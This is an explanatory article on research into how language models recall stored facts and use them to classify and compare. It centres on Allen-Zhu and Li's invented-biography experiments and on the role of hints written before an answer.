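# Recalling facts versus using them: how language models classify and compare what they have stored

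## What is the difference between storing a fact, recalling it and using it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, store many facts from the text they train on. But a model can store a fact without being able to recall it, or recall it without being able to use it to answer another question. For example, a model may give someone's birthday correctly and then fail to work out whether it falls in an even-numbered month, which most people who know a friend's birthday can do.

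Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.2, documented the failure in GPT-4 in the summer of 2023. They asked it for the birth dates of 4,779 people with Wikipedia biographies, and it scored 99%. They then asked whether each person was born in an even month and told it to answer yes or no concisely, so it could not write out the date first. GPT-4 was right 50.7% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, even though it could recall nearly all the dates. In examples where it wrote out the date before answering, it got the month question right. Allen-Zhu and Li had picked these people because an older model, GPT-3.5, already gave their birth dates correctly, so the 99% describes facts chosen for being easy to recall.

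### Tokens, weights and prompts

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. How text is split into tokens can affect which tasks are easy for a model. The tokenizer of GPT-2, a small older model that many experiments still use, turns each month name into one token and does the same with a year such as 1996. The tokenizers of the later Llama and Mistral models split the year into four tokens.

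The model is a stack of layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers for every token, using a much larger set of numbers called weights. One run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one new token. To write a sentence, the model repeats the pass with its latest token added to the input. A model that must answer yes or no immediately therefore has to find the birth date and judge the month within a single forward pass.

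Pretraining sets a model's weights by training it to predict the next token across a large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, often questions with their answers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains only a small correction, so that W becomes W + αAB, where α is a constant and A and B are thin matrices with few entries. Chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer. In the experiments on invented biographies, this text is only a "hint" of a word or two, such as "October" before "Yes".

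A model can get a fact from its weights, where training stored it, or from the prompt, where a user or search tool put it, and the difference matters. Allen-Zhu and Li note that GPT-4 could tell whether the sum of two numbers between 1 and 12 was even without writing out the sum. So it could evidently skip an intermediate step when the numbers were in the prompt. The trouble in the birthday test arose when the input to that step had to come from the weights.

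### Exact definitions and borderline cases

Let e be an entity, such as a person, and let a(e) be the value of one of its attributes, such as birth date. The examples below use two invented people from Allen-Zhu and Li's data. Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996 and studied Communications; Sabrina Eugeo Zuberg studied Music. Allen-Zhu and Li also gave each of 100 college majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99, with Communications at 28 and Music at 99.

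| Ability | What the model returns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | a(e) | What is Anya's birth date? October 2, 1996 |
| Classification | f(a(e)) | Was Anya born in an even month? Yes |
| Comparison, ranking task | g(a(e1), a(e2)), a yes or no | Is Anya's major luckier than Sabrina's? No |
| Comparison, subtraction task | g(a(e1), a(e2)), a number | How much luckier is Anya's major than Sabrina's? −71 |
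| Inverse search | the e for which a(e) = v | Who was born on October 2, 1996? Anya Briar Forger |

Knowledge manipulation means answering a question whose answer is a function of stored facts. Classification and comparison are its simplest forms. The model must also have learned the function. It can learn which numbers are even from ordinary text, but it can learn the luckiness scale only from the examples the researchers supplied. More complex questions combine several operations. To answer "Is A's wife's university ranked higher than B's?", the model must identify A's wife, who isn't named in the question, before it can recall her university.

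The definitions describe outputs and do not always predict which tasks will be hard for a model. For example, the year of a known birth date is formally a function of the date that discards the month and day, though most people would call giving it simple recall. In slides for *Physics of Language Models*, a model's accuracy on unseen questions is 100% for the full date and about 20% for the year alone. The training text always used the American format, with the year last, so the model had learned to produce "1996" after "October 2" and usually could not produce the year without first giving the month and day.

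Turning a month into its number, such as October into 10, is formally a classification with twelve categories, but Allen-Zhu and Li treat it as a rephrasing of the fact. Every month keeps its own label, so the model can learn "10" as another way of writing "October". It can't learn parity (whether the number is even or odd) this way, because six months share each answer. After fine-tuning on questions about 10,000 people, their model gave the month number correctly for 91.6% of other people but the parity for only 75.9%, even though a guess is right 8.3% of the time on the number and 50% on the parity.

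The city where a person works is harder to classify. The biography data state it in its own sentence, but it also follows from the employer, because the data use the city of the company's headquarters. Asking for the city is extraction if the model has stored the city with the person, and manipulation if it has stored only the employer and must derive the city from that. The wording of the question doesn't show which is happening, but the order of the answer sometimes does. The slides report 98% accuracy for "which company and where" and 5% for "where and which company" when the training biographies always named the company before the city.

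### Why storing a fact does not guarantee recalling it

In the weakest sense, a model has stored a fact if it can reproduce the text in which the fact appeared. Such a model may complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" with "Hodgenville" and still fail to answer "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) give this example in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.1, and they built a dataset to find out when models fail in this way.

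The bioS dataset describes 100,000 invented people. Each has a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. A program draws the first five independently and at random, so a person's birth city does not help predict their major. It then writes six sentences about each person, one per attribute, choosing a template for each from about fifty. Because the people are invented, the researchers know everything the model has read about them.

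They trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million weights from scratch on the biographies alone, for 540 passes. They then fine-tuned it on plain questions about half of the people ("What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?") and tested it on the same questions about the other half. The model had trained on the biographies of this second half but not on any questions about them. Only an exact match counted as correct.

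When each person had one biography, with the attributes always in the same order, the model memorised the text almost perfectly, with over 99% accuracy on the first token of each attribute. After fine-tuning, it could answer nearly every question about the people in the fine-tuning set, but its accuracy on held-out people averaged 9.7%. Much of that came from birth dates, which always came directly after the name and which the model got right 33% of the time. A model with 682 million weights, trained for 1,350 passes through the data, did no better with any of the fine-tuning settings the researchers tried.

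Describing the same person in several ways did help, a method Allen-Zhu and Li call knowledge augmentation. Five biographies with different wording but a fixed order raised held-out accuracy to 41%. Five shufflings of identical sentences raised it to 70%, and five biographies that varied both wording and order raised it to 96.6%. The architecture and training settings stayed the same, so the gain came from variety and not from longer training. Shuffling helped only when the same person appeared in more than one order, since a single biography in random order reached 4.4%, lower than a single one in fixed order.

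To see why, the researchers froze the network, apart from a small adjustment to the way it reads its input, and trained a linear classifier to predict a person's attributes from the numbers in the final layer at a chosen point in the biography. In the model trained on single biographies, the classifier could hardly predict the employer (about 2%, against 1.5% for guessing) until the last word before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had tied the employer to all the preceding text, including the birth date, city and university. This works for predicting the next word of a fixed text, because the preceding sentences identify the person as surely as the name does, but it doesn't help when a question supplies only the name.

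In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier could read all six attributes almost perfectly right after the name, before any of them had appeared in the text. In a further test, the network was given only a name. The classifier's accuracy in that test closely tracked how accurately the model could answer questions after fine-tuning. This is a correlation, but changing the training data changed both accuracies, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

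A model can learn to answer questions about people with only one biography each if it also trains on varied biographies of other people. When Allen-Zhu and Li added varied biographies of another 100,000 people, whom they call celebrities, and fine-tuned only on questions about the celebrities, accuracy for people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The model seems to learn a general way of attaching facts to names. General text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the extra biographies had to resemble the ones they were meant to help. If questions about half of the people were included in pretraining alongside the biographies, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% even with a single fixed biography per person, so the single biographies had contained enough information and the earlier failure came from introducing the questions too late.

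Real web text already repeats well-known facts in many wordings, which is consistent with how easily chatbots recall them. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) applied this idea to training data. On a test drawn from Wikipedia, adding repeated texts and questions improved results by 3.2%, and adding rewrites as well brought the gain to 6.9%. These gains are useful but much smaller than the rise from 9.7% to 96.6%, and a model already trained on web text does not start with only one fixed description of each fact.

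Paraphrasing may also be the wrong way to vary more complicated material. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, continued the training of open models on 36 recent research papers, court opinions and medical case reports, using the same number of tokens each time. In the run that most resembled ordinary pretraining, a model with 7 billion weights answered 37.2% of factual multiple-choice questions correctly after training on repeated originals, 37.5% when nine paraphrases were added, and 42.3% after training only on blog posts, textbook passages and question-and-answer pages about the same content. On questions that required combining stated facts, the scores were 42.1%, 41.7% and 50.9%. Paraphrases helped only when the model was trained on smaller batches of text. The biography recipe may transfer only in part because there are many ways to explain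 a legal argument but hardly any to explain a birth date.

Commercial models also store facts that they fail to recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed the test for knowing on a quarter to a third of them. Some of these failures are failures of inverse search, because the test includes the reverse questions.

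Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro stored almost as large a share of facts from the least-visited pages (94.5%) as from the most-visited (99.5%), but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones. This fits the biography experiments, since obscure people are described in few wordings. But obscure people also appear less often, and page views cannot separate the two explanations.

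Recognising an answer is easier than producing it. Calderon and colleagues found that reverse questions were no harder than forward ones when the model could choose from a list. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that recall and recognition emerge at different points in training, in the same order across model families and sizes. A multiple-choice score can therefore overstate what a model can recall unaided.

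### Why models trained on web text cannot settle the matter

A commercial model's answers about real people are hard to interpret, although asking for them would be simpler than inventing people. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in the conference version of *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.2, work through the question "Was Joe Biden born in an odd year?" Biden was born in 1942, so the answer is no.

A model that answers "no" when asked whether Joe Biden was born in an odd year may have combined "Biden was born in 1942" with "1942 is even", which is manipulation. It may instead have seen an equivalent question, such as "Is Joe Biden's birth year divisible by 2?", and memorised the answer, or it may have guessed, which works half the time. A wrong answer is also ambiguous. The model may not know the birth year or what "odd" means. Or it may know both, and answer correctly when asked about each,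 but fail to combine them, and only this failure is evidence against its ability to manipulate knowledge.

GPT-4 scored 99% on birth dates, so missing facts can't be the main reason it has trouble judging whether someone was born in an even month. Allen-Zhu and Li concede that it may have learned poorly how to tell even months from odd ones, because they could not know how many such questions its training data contained.

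StrategyQA, an earlier benchmark, contains 2,780 yes-or-no questions that depend on facts the question does not mention (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021, *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*). For example, "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" requires the same dates as "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?", but the reader has to work out that those dates are needed. Crowd workers wrote each question from a single Wikipedia term, and the researchers threw out any question that at least four of five existing models answered correctly.

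Each question in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* comes with a breakdown into steps that closely match the definitions above. Deciding whether the Battle of Peleliu or the Seven Days Battles lasted longer takes two extractions, one for the length of each, and a function g that compares them. However, the benchmark tests more than a model's ability to use the facts in its weights. Asked whether a pear would sink in water, a model can fail because it does not see which facts are relevant, or because it never learned the density of a pear. Allen-Zhu and Li also point out that when GPT-4 answers such a question correctly, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it had seen the question before.

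That worry has grown as training sets have grown. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six leading models for signs of memorisation on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and flagged 72.5% of the sampled questions on average. Accuracy in law and ethics fell by about 20 percentage points when the questions were asked more indirectly. Part of that drop could be because indirect questions are harder, but it would be unwise to treat the original scores as evidence of reasoning alone.

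*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of contamination. In test-data contamination, the training data contain the test questions or near copies. In task contamination, they contain other examples of the same task. A model trained on 10,000 similar problems may solve the next one by habit, while a model that has seen only three would have to reason. The biography experiments exclude test-data contamination but deliberately allow task exposure. A model has to see the even-month question applied to some people, because otherwise its failure on others might only mean that it never learned the task.

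This setup is less realistic, since template sentences about six attributes capture little of human knowledge and the models are small by commercial standards. But it lets researchers deal one at a time with the causes that are hard to separate in the Biden question. No question about a held-out person appears in training, so the model cannot have memorised the reply. For the manipulation tests, Allen-Zhu and Li used models that already extracted birth dates for nearly 100% of held-out people and majors for 98%, so missing facts explain very little. The models also train on thousands of worked examples that apply the function to other people. If a model still answers wrongly, the remaining explanation is that it fails to apply that function to a fact it can recall.

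## How well can a model classify or compare facts it recalls perfectly?

The model that Allen-Zhu and Li tested could recall almost every birth date and major, but when it had to answer questions that depend on those facts without writing anything first, its accuracy ranged from 95% to about 1%. It did best at judging whether a birth month is even and worst at giving the difference between two majors' luckiness scores, where it did no better than guessing.

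### How the experiment works

The main model is the small GPT-2-style network from the recall experiments, in the version trained on five varied biographies per person. Allen-Zhu and Li set aside half of the 100,000 invented people for testing.

They drew training groups of 2,500 to 50,000 people from the other 50,000, fine-tuned the model on questions about one group, and tested it on the same task using the people they had set aside. For comparisons, they paired people within each half, so no one in a test question had appeared in a training question.

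Every fine-tuning run lasted 50,000 steps, with 48 text sequences per step. A run on 50,000 people therefore trained for as long as a run on 2,500, so any gain from the larger group comes from questions about more people, not from longer training.

The researchers applied low-rank adaptation to the layer that reads the input tokens and to some of the matrices that move information between tokens. Retraining all the weights gave worse results. They also tried longer answers, such as a full sentence saying that the person was born in an even month, and answers padded with filler words. Neither made a noticeable difference, so extra tokens did not help unless they carried the needed fact.

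Accuracy on the training people easily reaches 100% because the model can memorise an answer for each name, so all the scores below are for the test people.

### One pair of people worked through

Anya's birthday is in October and Sabrina's is in September. Their majors, Communications and Music, have luckiness scores of 28 and 99. The questions about them require these steps:

- **Parity.** Recall that Anya's month is October, treat October as 10, and find that 10 is even. The answer is yes.
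- **Ranking.** To decide whether Anya's birthday falls in a later month than Sabrina's, recall October and September and compare 10 with 9. The answer is yes. (The paper prints "No" for this example, apparently by mistake.) To decide whether Anya's major is luckier, recall both majors and compare 28 with 99. The answer is no.
- **Subtraction.** The months differ by 10 − 9 = 1 and the luckiness scores by 28 − 99 = −71.
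- **Sorting into classes.** The researchers also asked for the remainder when a number is divided by 5, 6 or 20. Anya's month leaves 4 when divided by 6, and her major's score leaves 3 when divided by 5. The second question sorts the 100 majors into five classes of 20.

The biographies mention neither luckiness nor the number of a month. The model had read only biographies before fine-tuning, so it didn't know which months count as even. "Even month" was as arbitrary a category to it as a luckiness class, and it had to learn both from the training questions.

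Chance accuracy on the yes-or-no questions can exceed 50%. Two people share a birth month one time in twelve, and the correct answer to "is A's month later?" is then no, so a model that always answers no is right 54.2% of the time on months and 50.5% on majors. In subtraction, the most common difference is zero, so always answering zero is correct for 8.3% of month pairs and 1% of major pairs.

### Why twelve months should need few examples

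Because each month name is a single token, the parity rule is a table with twelve entries. Someone who knew everyone's birth month could fill it in after seeing one example for each month. If the examples were random, covering all twelve months would take about 37 people on average. Ranking two months takes at most a table of 12 × 12 = 144 entries, which about 800 random pairs would cover. Allen-Zhu and Li make the same argument more loosely, estimating that in theory parity needs on the order of 12 examples and ranking 144.

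These counts are minimums that apply if the learner is told in advance that the answer depends on the month. The model is given a name, a question and an answer, so it must also learn which of the person's attributes matters. That should somewhat raise the number of examples needed, but even the smallest training group had about 208 people per month, and the model trained on it classified parity correctly only 60.4% of the time.

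### How accurate the direct answers were

The table gives the percentage of correct direct answers about test people, by the number of people covered in the training questions.

| Task | Chance | 10,000 people | 25,000 people | 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0 | 75.9 | 86.4 | 95.3 |
| Whose birth month is later? | 54.2 | 65.4 | 75.6 | 85.6 |
| Difference between birth months | 8.3 | 18.8 | 46.7 | 67.2 |
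| Luckiness class of a major (five classes) | 20.0 | 23.6 | 24.6 | 31.6 |
| Whose major is luckier? | 50.5 | 52.5 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Difference in luckiness | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Accuracy on the month tasks rises steadily with the number of people used in training. The model can evidently learn to use a month without writing it down, though it needs thousands of examples to learn a table of twelve entries. The difference between two months is harder to learn than their order, and accuracy on both was still rising at 50,000 people.

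Training on five times as many people barely helps the model with majors, raising ranking accuracy by 1.4 percentage points and leaving subtraction accuracy unchanged. The training questions contained enough information to learn the luckiness scale, even though a model trained on differences never sees the score of a single major. When the same model wrote out both majors before answering, it gave the correct difference 98.4% of the time.

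The researchers also tested the day of the month, which has 28 possible values. With 50,000 people in the training set, the model ranked two days correctly 56.7% of the time (chance is 51.8%) and subtracted them correctly 4.0% of the time (chance is 3.6%). These scores fall between those for 12 months and 100 majors, which suggests that comparison gets harder as the number of possible values grows. The evidence is weaker than for months because this model could recall the day for only 82.3% of people.

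Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the tests with a Llama-style network of the same size. It scored almost the same on parity with 50,000 training people (95.0%) and on both comparisons of majors. Although Allen-Zhu and Li call the results almost identical, the Llama model did much worse on other tasks. It ranked months correctly 64.3% of the time instead of 85.6%, and subtracted them correctly 43.7% of the time instead of 67.2%. With 10,000 training people it was better at parity, at 86.3%. For both networks, comparison is harder than parity and majors are harder than months, but the number of examples a task needs depends on the architecture as well as the task.

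### Renaming a fact is easier than grouping it

According to the paper's appendix, the model was right 91.7% of the time when asked for a major's full luckiness score, from 0 to 99. When the question asked only which of five classes the major belonged to, accuracy fell to 31.6%, even though the class follows directly from the score.

Random guesses are right much more often with five classes than with a hundred, so the raw percentages are hard to compare. The last column below corrects for this by assuming each answer is either reliably correct or a random guess. If guessing alone would give accuracy c and the model's accuracy is p, the share of answers that aren't guesses is (p − c)/(1 − c). All the figures are percentages for direct answers after training on data about 50,000 people.

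| Answer requested | Values sharing each answer | Chance | Accuracy | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month as a number | 1 | 8.3 | 99.4 | 99 |
| Month, six classes | 2 | 16.7 | 98.2 | 98 |
| Month, even or odd | 6 | 50.0 | 95.3 | 91 |
| Major as a number | 1 | 1.0 | 91.7 | 92 |
| Major, twenty classes | 5 | 5.0 | 33.4 | 30 |
| Major, five classes | 20 | 20.0 | 31.6 | 15 |

For both attributes, the known fraction falls as more values have the same answer. Allen-Zhu and Li observe that accuracy is good only when the task is to rephrase a fact, which they call transfer learning, but they do not investigate why. The explanations below are inferences from their figures.

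A shortage of examples for each value does not explain the difference. Training on 50,000 people gives about 500 examples of each major, for both the score question and the class question. Training on 5,000 people gives about 417 examples of each month, and the model's parity accuracy was then 67.3%, equivalent to answering correctly for about 35% of people and guessing for the rest. On the five-class question about majors, which had slightly more examples per value, the equivalent figure was only 15%.

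One possible explanation is that majors behave like month numbers, in that renaming only attaches a new label to a distinction the model already makes. The five-class question requires the model to give the same answer for 20 majors that have nothing in common, and not to give that answer for the other 80.

Another possible explanation is that the class answers teach the model less. Learning that Anya's score is 28 picks out one of a hundred possibilities, which provides about 6.6 bits of information, while learning that she belongs to class 3 provides about 2.3 bits. Each person's class is also easier to memorise, so the model may be less likely to learn the general rule. The published results cannot separate these two explanations. An experiment could do so by comparing arbitrary classes with classes of the same size whose members the model already represents as similar.

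Experiments on models trained on ordinary text give some support to the idea that existing distinctions matter. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took 70 relations that models could already recall, such as the continent a place is in, and gave every answer an arbitrary new name. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned eleven open models, with 2 to 27 billion weights, on the new names for some places, without stating the rule. A model that had learned "crab" for Paris should also answer "crab" for Munich.

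Every model learned its training examples perfectly, but success on new subjects varied greatly between relations. The best predictor of success was how well a simple linear classifier could recover the original answer from the model's internal numbers before fine-tuning. Across relations, this measure had a correlation with success of 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model (1 is a perfect correlation). How well the model could recall the original answer had a lower correlation with success, at 0.63 to 0.74, which fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 when Mehri and Schütze held the first measure constant.

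They call facts "active" if a model can build on them in this way and "inert" if it can only recall them. Their new labels always follow a grouping that the model already has. For example, every place called "crab" is in Europe. They did not test labels that follow no such grouping, such as an arbitrary luckiness class. Linear readability is also not enough for every task. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a person's attributes were almost linearly readable from the name in the biography models, but those models still failed to sort majors into five classes.

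Renaming can take far less training than the biography experiments suggest. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 9 billion weights on invented people, each linked to one of five cities. For a fifth of the people, they also gave the matching language, such as French for Paris. The models then had to name the language for everyone else. The correct answer's average position in the model's list of ten candidates was between 0.00 and 0.13, where 0 means first place.

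Huang and colleagues report that training on about four people per city could be enough, compared with thousands in the biography experiments. But the models had probably learned during pretraining that people in Paris speak French. When they used made-up links instead, such as one between a profession and a colour, the average position of the correct answer ranged from 0.15 to 4.55. A model that had learned only which five answers were possible, and guessed among them, would average 2. Seventeen of the 20 combinations of model and made-up link did better than that, some only slightly. Every city in these tests had its own language, so the finding about fast learning applies to renaming, not grouping.

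Models can also learn some groupings easily, such as cities that share a country. In *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, Peng, An and colleagues (2025) found that when Llama 3 models complete "X lives in the country of", the scores they give to possible countries are close to a linear function of the scores they give to possible cities in the matching sentence. When the researchers taught a model a new city for someone, its answer about the country changed too, provided that the link between city and country was both strong and accurate. Where the link was strong but wrong, the model made errors. For example, teaching it that someone lived in Indianapolis made it more likely to answer India.

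Peng and colleagues found that a simplified network lost the ability to learn such links when they changed the pairings, for example by matching Paris with Japan. So the difficulty probably doesn't depend only on how many values share an answer. A grouping seems to be easy to learn when pretraining has already brought its members together, as it has with French cities, and hard when the model must build it from unrelated items. The luckiness classes are an extreme case of grouping unrelated items, so a result for them should not be used to predict how a model will handle categories such as "science degrees".

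### Practising recall first changes little

A model trained only on biographies has never answered a question, so it might classify and compare facts better if it first practised stating them directly. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by fine-tuning the model on questions such as "What major did Anya Briar Forger study?" before training it on both tasks.

With 50,000 training people, this practice raised accuracy from 95.3% to 96.3% on parity and from 85.6% to 88.6% on month ranking. It did not help with majors, where accuracy went from 53.9% to 53.6% on ranking and from 31.6% to 30.0% on the five-class question. The paper reports one figure per setting, without error bars, so differences of one or two points may be noise.

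A few results changed more. Month subtraction rose from 67.2% to 78.1%, and month ranking in the Llama-style model rose from 64.3% to 82.9%. With only 10,000 people in the training set, recall practice reduced accuracy at giving a major's score from 30.1% to 8.9%, though the difference had vanished by 25,000. Recall practice sometimes speeds up learning on a task the model was already learning, but in these tests it did not make the model succeed at a task on which it was close to chance. Unfamiliarity with questions is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. Saying "Communications" when asked for a major and using Communications in a calculation seem to be separate skills, and training the first does little to improve the second.

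### What a larger model and more examples achieve

Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the comparison tasks with 5 million invented people and a 24-layer Mistral-style network 5.5 times as large, to test whether the failures came from a small model or too little data. The training biographies varied far more in wording and order than the five per person in the main experiment. The fine-tuning questions covered up to 2.5 million people. The last column of the table gives accuracy for the model that had first practised recall.

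| Task | Chance | 50,000 people | 500,000 people | 1 million people | 2.5 million people | 2.5 million, after practising recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose day of the month is later? | 51.8 | 66.7 | 75.0 | 82.3 | 87.0 | 88.0 |
| Difference between days | 3.6 | 4.4 | 25.0 | 35.1 | 49.9 | 51.6 |
| Whose major is luckier? | 50.5 | 51.4 | 56.1 | 63.8 | 69.7 | 73.0 |
| Difference in luckiness | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.8 |

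The paper's text does not match this table. Allen-Zhu and Li write that ranking 100 majors "barely outperforms random" even with 2.5 million training samples, and they make a similar claim in the 2025 conference version. But their figures are 69.7% and 73.0%, about 20 percentage points above chance. The description does fit subtracting majors, where accuracy stays between 1% and 4%. They also call the 2.5 million "samples", although the tables count people. Even 50,000 people can form more than a billion pairs, so far more comparisons are available for training than there are people.

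Most of the improvement seems to come from including more people in the training questions rather than from the larger network. When the questions covered the same 50,000 people, the larger model ranked majors correctly 51.4% of the time, slightly less often than the small one. It did better on days, at 66.7% against 56.7%, but the small model often could not recall the day. The two experiments also differ in tokenizer, learning rate and number of biographies, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

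A ranking score of 73% does not show that the model compares the two majors. Suppose a model used only Anya's major, answering yes if Anya's score was above the middle of the scale and no otherwise. Averaged over all majors, it would be right 75% of the time. On subtraction it would score 1%, no better than chance, because every possible major for Sabrina gives a different answer and all are equally likely. Both scores are close to what the larger model achieved.

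A model with only a rough idea of both majors would score about the same. If it knew only whether each major was in the luckier or unluckier half, it would rank about 75% of pairs correctly and get about 2% of the differences right. The published scores do not show whether the model used either method. But a model could get these scores without combining two exact values, and the near-total failure at subtraction suggests that this one did not combine them.

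The scores for months and days are stronger evidence. A model that used only one person's month or day would also be limited to 75%, since the limit is the same for 12, 28 or 100 equally likely values. The small model reached 85.6% on months with 50,000 training people, and the larger one reached 87.0% on days with 2.5 million, so each must have used information about both people. Their subtraction scores, 67.2% for months and 49.9% for days, also support this, since a model that used only one value would have scored at chance.

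### Which failures are impossible and which are expensive

Allen-Zhu and Li state their conclusion at different strengths. In the abstract, they write that models "cannot efficiently manipulate" knowledge from pretraining, and they describe the weakness as inherent. In their slides for the paper, they call manipulation "impossible" without a chain of thought and give the accuracy on month parity as 50%. No fine-tuned model in the paper's tables scored that low on parity. Even with only 2,500 people in the training set, accuracy was 60.4%, and with 50,000 it was 95.3%. They add in the same slides that high accuracy takes extremely large fine-tuning sets, about 25,000 samples for 12 months and 2.5 million for 100 objects, which implies that manipulation is inefficient rather than impossible.

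The model got better at classifying, ranking and subtracting months and days as the training questions covered more people, and its accuracy on parity came close to perfect. It needed tens of thousands of examples to learn a table of twelve entries, which is very inefficient, but it did learn to apply a function to a fact it had not stated.

Subtracting majors is the clearest failure within the range tested. Accuracy stayed at about 1% in all three architectures as the number of people in the training data grew from 10,000 to 2.5 million, apart from the single result of 3.8%. Accuracy at ranking majors improved with millions of people, but so far only to a level that a model could reach without comparing two exact values. It is unknown whether it would rise past 75%.

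Sorting majors into five classes is harder to judge because accuracy was still rising at 50,000 training people, from 24.6% to 31.6% over the last doubling, and Allen-Zhu and Li did not include the task in the larger run. Accuracy could still improve with more people, since the larger model was also close to chance at subtracting days with 50,000 training people but reached 49.9% with 2.5 million.

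## Why does stating the fact first help, and where does it fail?

A model that correctly subtracts two majors' luckiness scores about 1% of the time does so 98.4% of the time if it first names the majors. Allen-Zhu and Li found this by adding hints to some of the fine-tuning examples. If the question is how much luckier Anya's major is than Sabrina's, the answer with a hint is "Communications; Music. −71", and the answer without one is "−71".

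Each training question had a 50% chance of including a hint, so the model practised answering with and without one. A special token marked which kind of answer to give. In the tests, the researchers supplied only the question and this token. The model had to produce the hint itself, for people it had seen no questions about, and could get it wrong.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers about test people after fine-tuning on questions about 50,000 other people. The last column shows how often the model stated a person's month or major correctly in its hint.

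| Task | Direct answer, no hints in training | Direct answer, hints in training | Hint first, then answer | Hint correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 95.3 | 97.5 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| Whose birth month is later? | 85.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 | 98.5 |
| Difference between birth months | 67.2 | 63.0 | 95.4 | 97.8 |
| Luckiness class of a major (five classes) | 31.6 | 34.2 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
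| Whose major is luckier? | 53.9 | 55.0 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| Difference in luckiness | 1.1 | 1.2 | 98.4 | 99.3 |

Training a model with hints barely changes its accuracy when it must answer without them. No task went from near chance to reliable, but some improved. Accuracy on parity rose from 75.9% to 80.3% with 10,000 people in the training data, and the Llama-style model's accuracy on month ranking rose from 64.3% to 73.8% with 50,000. Allen-Zhu and Li's conclusion that training with hints does not help in this case is therefore slightly too strong.

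Models also need far fewer training examples when they write a hint before answering. After training on questions about 10,000 people, the small model ranked majors correctly 88.8% of the time when it wrote a hint. The larger Mistral-style model, which answered directly, reached 69.7% after training on questions about 2.5 million people.

### Predicting the accuracy from the hints

If the model relies on its hint, we should be able to predict its accuracy from how often the hint is right. Suppose it answers correctly whenever the hint is right and guesses otherwise. With 10,000 people used for training, the hint for the parity question was right 91.0% of the time. The predicted accuracy is therefore 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 95.5%, and the measured accuracy was 94.2%.

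A comparison needs two correct hints. If each is right with probability h, and the errors are independent, both are right with probability h². For the difference between two birth months, h was 78.1% with 10,000 training people, so both hints should be right in 61.0% of comparisons and at least one should be wrong in the other 39.0%. If the model guesses in those cases, with an 8.3% chance of success, its overall accuracy should be 64.2%. The measured accuracy was 61.5%.

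Allen-Zhu and Li give these two calculations as evidence that success depends mainly on producing the right hint. The same formula works less well for the difference between two majors' scores:

| People in training questions | Hint correct | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 82.5 | 68.4 | 21.6 |
| 25,000 | 96.7 | 93.6 | 89.1 |
| 50,000 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 98.4 |

With 10,000 training people, the model must often have named both majors correctly and still given the wrong difference. There are 100 × 100 ordered pairs of majors, and the model had not yet learned to subtract their scores, even with both names written out. With a hint, the model no longer has to use a fact it has not stated, but it must still learn the function.

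### What a direct answer lacks

These results support an argument by elimination, which is clearest for ranking majors after training on 50,000 people:

1. The model can recall the fact. It names a test person's major correctly 99.5% of the time.
2. The model has learned the function. After naming both majors, it ranks them correctly 99.6% of the time.
3. The same network, with the same weights, is right only 55.0% of the time when it answers directly.
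4. So a direct answer must lack the link between the two abilities. The model does not pass the recalled major on to the luckiness order without writing it down.

The third step rules out the possibility that a model trained with hints learned more than one trained without them. The first step is weaker for small training groups. After fine-tuning on parity questions about 2,500 people, the model got only 64.5% of its hints right, and practising recall beforehand raised this to 69.1%. Some of the wrong direct answers in this group may therefore come from failed recall.

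Writing the majors down helps because they become part of the input for the next forward pass, so the model no longer has to find them in its weights. When two numbers are in the prompt, GPT-4 can judge whether their sum is even. This fits the explanation, but it is weak evidence that the model can calculate without writing out the steps. The numbers run from 1 to 12, so there are only 144 possible questions, and GPT-4 may have memorised the answers. It could also answer without adding the numbers if it knows whether each one is even.

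### Other explanations for the gap

A hint also gives the model more supervision, because it shows that a question about luck depends on the major, which a bare "yes" does not. But the model in the argument above was trained on thousands of hinted examples with the same question wording, and its direct answers were still close to chance, so learning which fact matters was evidently not enough. The model may have learned this only for answers that begin with a hint, since nothing in the training rewarded it for finding the major without stating it.

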